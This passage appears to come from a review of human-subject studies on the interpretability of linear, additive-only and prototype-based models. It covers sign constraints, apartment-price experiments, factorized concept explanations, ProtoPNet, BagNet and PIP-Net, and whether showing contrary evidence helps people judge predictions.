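The first two rows have similar accuracy but different numbers of variables. The first and third have the same eight variables but different accuracy, which students who saw only the equations couldn't have known. Neither comparison is fully controlled, but each controls for the difference in the other, and students clearly preferred the equations without negative weights in both.

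Among the equations with constrained signs, the students rated the shortest ones lowest, so brevity does not explain the preference. The difference between the two constrained methods was 0.72, just above the 0.71 that the test required for significance. Pazzani and Bay suggest that people may be less willing to use a model that ignores many variables, which would be a problem for designers who treat sparsity as a benefit in itself.

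The students only gave ratings, and the study didn't test whether they could calculate a salary with the equations or spot a bad estimate. The method they liked best was also the least accurate. The rule requires each weight to have the sign people expect, which need not be positive. In credit scoring, an application Pazzani and Bay mention, it would normally require a negative weight for debt. The study is good evidence that people dislike a minus sign where they expect a plus, but not that they dislike minus signs in general.

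On five of six data sets, regression with constrained signs predicted unseen cases better than ordinary regression. It did worse on the other, which concerned housing costs.

### Predicting a model and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people could do with a linear model in four larger experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its prediction. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed only in what the screen displayed.

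The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts a constant $260,000. Both weights and both inputs are non-negative, so this is an additive-only model with a negative bias. The eight-feature model keeps these numbers and adds six more weights, which follow from the predictions that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published:

| Feature | Weight |
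|---|---|
| Each bedroom | +$90,000 |
| Each room of any kind | −$25,000 |
| Each day on the market | −$200 |
| Each dollar of maintenance fee | −$110 |
| Each mile from the subway | +$100,000 |
| Each mile from a school | +$100,000 |

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions more accurately than the other groups. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. This additive-only model was the easiest to simulate, but it had only two features, compared with eight in the other model. Eight multiplications are harder than two whatever their signs, so the number of features could explain the whole advantage.

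Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the negative weight on total rooms may have confused people. The positive weight on distance from the subway could be just as confusing, since buyers usually pay more to live near a station. Forbidding negative weights would prevent only the first of these problems.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On typical apartments, people who saw the simple model's weights followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Both groups would have made smaller errors if they had accepted the predictions. People reported slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model in the first experiment, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but there was no significant difference in the second.

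The experiments also tested whether people would correct a bad prediction. One invented apartment had 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model adds the full weight for each bathroom and predicts $1,516,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw only the prediction.

In a fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, seeing the weights again made people less likely to correct its predictions. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. There was also no difference in the third experiment, in which people gave their own estimates before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distract people from the apartment.

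Showing people the arithmetic of an additive-only model can therefore make them worse at catching its errors. The fourth experiment included no model with mixed signs, so it is unknown whether one would distract people more. The model overprices because it is additive. A third bathroom adds as much to the predicted price as the first, no matter how few bedrooms there are, and a negative weight on some other feature would not change that.

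*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested a different skill, the ability to tell which of two models is more accurate. Ridge regression, the simplest explanation method tested, worked best. It fits a linear model with a penalty on squared weights and allows both positive and negative weights, so the result favors simple linear explanations but not non-negative ones in particular. The number of features had no detectable effect. Shorter models seem to help when people have to reproduce a calculation, and less when they only have to judge a model's quality.

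### Recognizing factorized concepts

The best experimental support for non-negativity concerns the concepts inside a network. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, extracted concepts from image networks using non-negative matrix factorization, clustering and principal component analysis. They showed people a photograph with one concept highlighted and five rows of example images, each row representing one concept, and asked them to pick the row that matched the highlighted concept. The survey was completed by 157 participants in nine groups. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, where guessing would give 20%.

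| Network and images | Factorization | Clustering | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, everyday photographs | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
| Inception-V3, everyday photographs | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

Factorization beat principal components in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only with Inception-V3. Clustering also produces non-negative concepts here, because each is an average of non-negative activations. In both ResNet50 settings, the two non-negative methods did far better than principal components, as one would expect from Lee and Seung's argument about cancellation.

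Other differences could contribute. Zhang and colleagues did not match the concepts for sparsity. They also illustrated each concept with its highest-scoring images, which leaves out low scores that may also be meaningful for a principal component. The experiment did not test class weights, which the method takes from the original network and allows to be negative.

The ratings show why preference is a weak measure. With ResNet50 and everyday photographs, people who saw principal components were right half as often as those who saw factorized concepts, yet the two groups reported almost the same confidence (78.3 and 77.7 percent). Their ratings of how well they understood the explanations did not differ significantly either. The concepts people recognized best were also not the most accurate summary of the network, since principal components reproduced its outputs most faithfully.

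*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether factorized concepts help people predict a network's decisions. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images. The table shows their accuracy in percent, averaged over three sessions. The clustered concepts come from ACE, an earlier method, and the last column adds maps of where each concept appears in the image.

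| Task | No explanation | Clustered concepts | Factorized concepts | Factorized concepts with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 | 71.0 | 84.8 | 94.5 |
| Kinds of leaves | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Two species of fox | 59.9 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

Factorized concepts helped a lot in the first task and moderately in the second. In the third, people did worse with any concept explanation than with none. The first task used a biased classifier, where a single well-chosen concept may reveal most of the rule.

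The comparison with ACE does not isolate the effect of factorization, because ACE also differs in how it cuts up images and discards outliers, and no group saw principal components. Fel and colleagues rank concepts by how much the network's output varies when each concept changes, so a concept that lowers the score is as important as one that raises it by the same amount. People can evidently learn to predict a network from non-negative concepts even when the explanation is not a sum of non-negative contributions.

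In a separate test of whether the concepts are coherent, people looked for the odd one out among five image crops, four of which shared a concept. Machine learning experts found it 70 percent of the time and other volunteers 61 percent.

### Do prototypes help people judge a prediction?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of visual explanations, with 50 people in each, including tests of ProtoPNet. When people saw one prediction with its explanation, they believed 73.2 percent of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6 percent of its wrong ones. When they chose among four explained predictions for an image that the model had classified correctly, they picked the right one 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

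These results reveal little about negative weights because, after pilot studies, Kim and colleagues left out most of the technical detail and mainly showed participants which patches matched which prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design for hiding the activation values and grouping prototypes by class, so that participants did not follow the model's procedure. However, people's ratings of how similar the patches looked had no significant relationship to ProtoPNet's similarity scores, so people may reject the individual scores even if they understand how the model adds them.

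Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, which scores small regions of an image separately and adds the results for each class. Its heatmaps show high values in red and low values in blue. People saw four heatmaps and had to predict which class the model would choose by finding the heatmap with the most red and least blue. On bird photographs, they succeeded 50.4 percent of the time when the model was right and 30.0 percent when it was wrong. Knowing that a score is a sum evidently doesn't enable people to estimate that sum by eye. Removing the blue regions might make the task easier, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

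Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

Experts have more directly judged the prototypes of a model with non-negative weights. *PIPNet3D* (De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) adapted PIP-Net to brain scans of 243 people with Alzheimer's disease and 307 without it. Two radiologists rated 35 prototypes. They judged that 90 percent showed a pattern that fitted the class the prototype supported, and that 70 percent lay in a brain region the disease typically affects.

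The location score was 87 percent for prototypes that supported Alzheimer's and only 54 percent for those that supported a healthy brain. De Santi and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because training requires evidence for every class, even one defined by the absence of disease. A single additive-only score for the disease would avoid this problem, since a healthy scan would collect few points and would not need visible parts to support it.

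The radiologists could also find faults in the model. One prototype added points for a healthy brain but showed enlarged ventricles, which both radiologists recognized as a possible sign of Alzheimer's. Removing the prototypes whose patterns did not fit caused no significant change in accuracy. Being able to find and remove such faults is an advantage of a short scoring sheet with recognizable items, though an equally short sheet with some negative weights might allow the same corrections.

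A model can be readable without using the patterns people use. Pinto and Paquette trained a network to detect students who exploit a tutoring program's hints instead of working out the answers. They pushed its weights towards 0 or 1, so that each pattern became a list of features that must be present. The network agreed with expert labels about as well as an earlier model built from experts' own patterns, scoring 0.319 to the earlier model's 0.330 on a scale that corrects for chance. But it used 132 patterns with an average of 12.0 features each, compared with the experts' 13 patterns and average of 4.9 features. None of its patterns matched any of the experts'.

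In the user study in *Personalized Interpretability*, people split unclear PIP-Net prototypes and judge the results. The class weights stay non-negative throughout, so the study examines the clarity of the prototypes, not the effect of the non-negativity constraint.

### Showing the evidence against an answer

If an additive-only classifier displays only the winning class's contributions, every item shown supports the answer. People who already pay too little attention to contrary evidence might then become overconfident. Kim and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, since people believed more than half of the wrong predictions with all four methods tested. But BagNet's heatmaps can show weak or contrary regions in blue, and people still believed 57.6 percent of its wrong predictions, compared with 53.6 percent for ProtoPNet. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison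 to settle whether showing contrary evidence helps, but the blue regions clearly did not solve the problem.

Showing people rival answers side by side did not reliably help them spot mistakes either. When the model was wrong, people who compared four Grad-CAM heatmaps found the correct class 26.4 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. With BagNet, the figure was 32.0 percent.

Two proposals make contrary evidence central to explanations. David Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggested in 2021 explaining a classifier's answer through weights of evidence, listing what counts for and against it. Tim Miller's *evaluative AI*, proposed in 2023, does not recommend an answer. Instead, the user considers several possible answers, and the system provides evidence for and against each.

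An additive-only model can partly support such a display by listing each rival's points beside those of the leading answer. In the earlier PIP-Net example, the reader would see class B's 5 points beside class A's 9.6. This works when a feature that counts against A also supports B, but the model cannot represent a feature that makes A unlikely without favoring any listed alternative.

An experimenter could test whether hiding contrary evidence does harm by showing people the same decisions with and without the opposing evidence, including decisions the model gets wrong, and comparing their accuracy and confidence. The experiment would also need to control whether people make their own judgement before or after seeing the evidence. In the apartment experiments, seeing the weights did no measurable harm once people had made their own estimates, so asking for a judgement first may protect people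 from a one-sided explanation as much as showing them the opposing evidence would.
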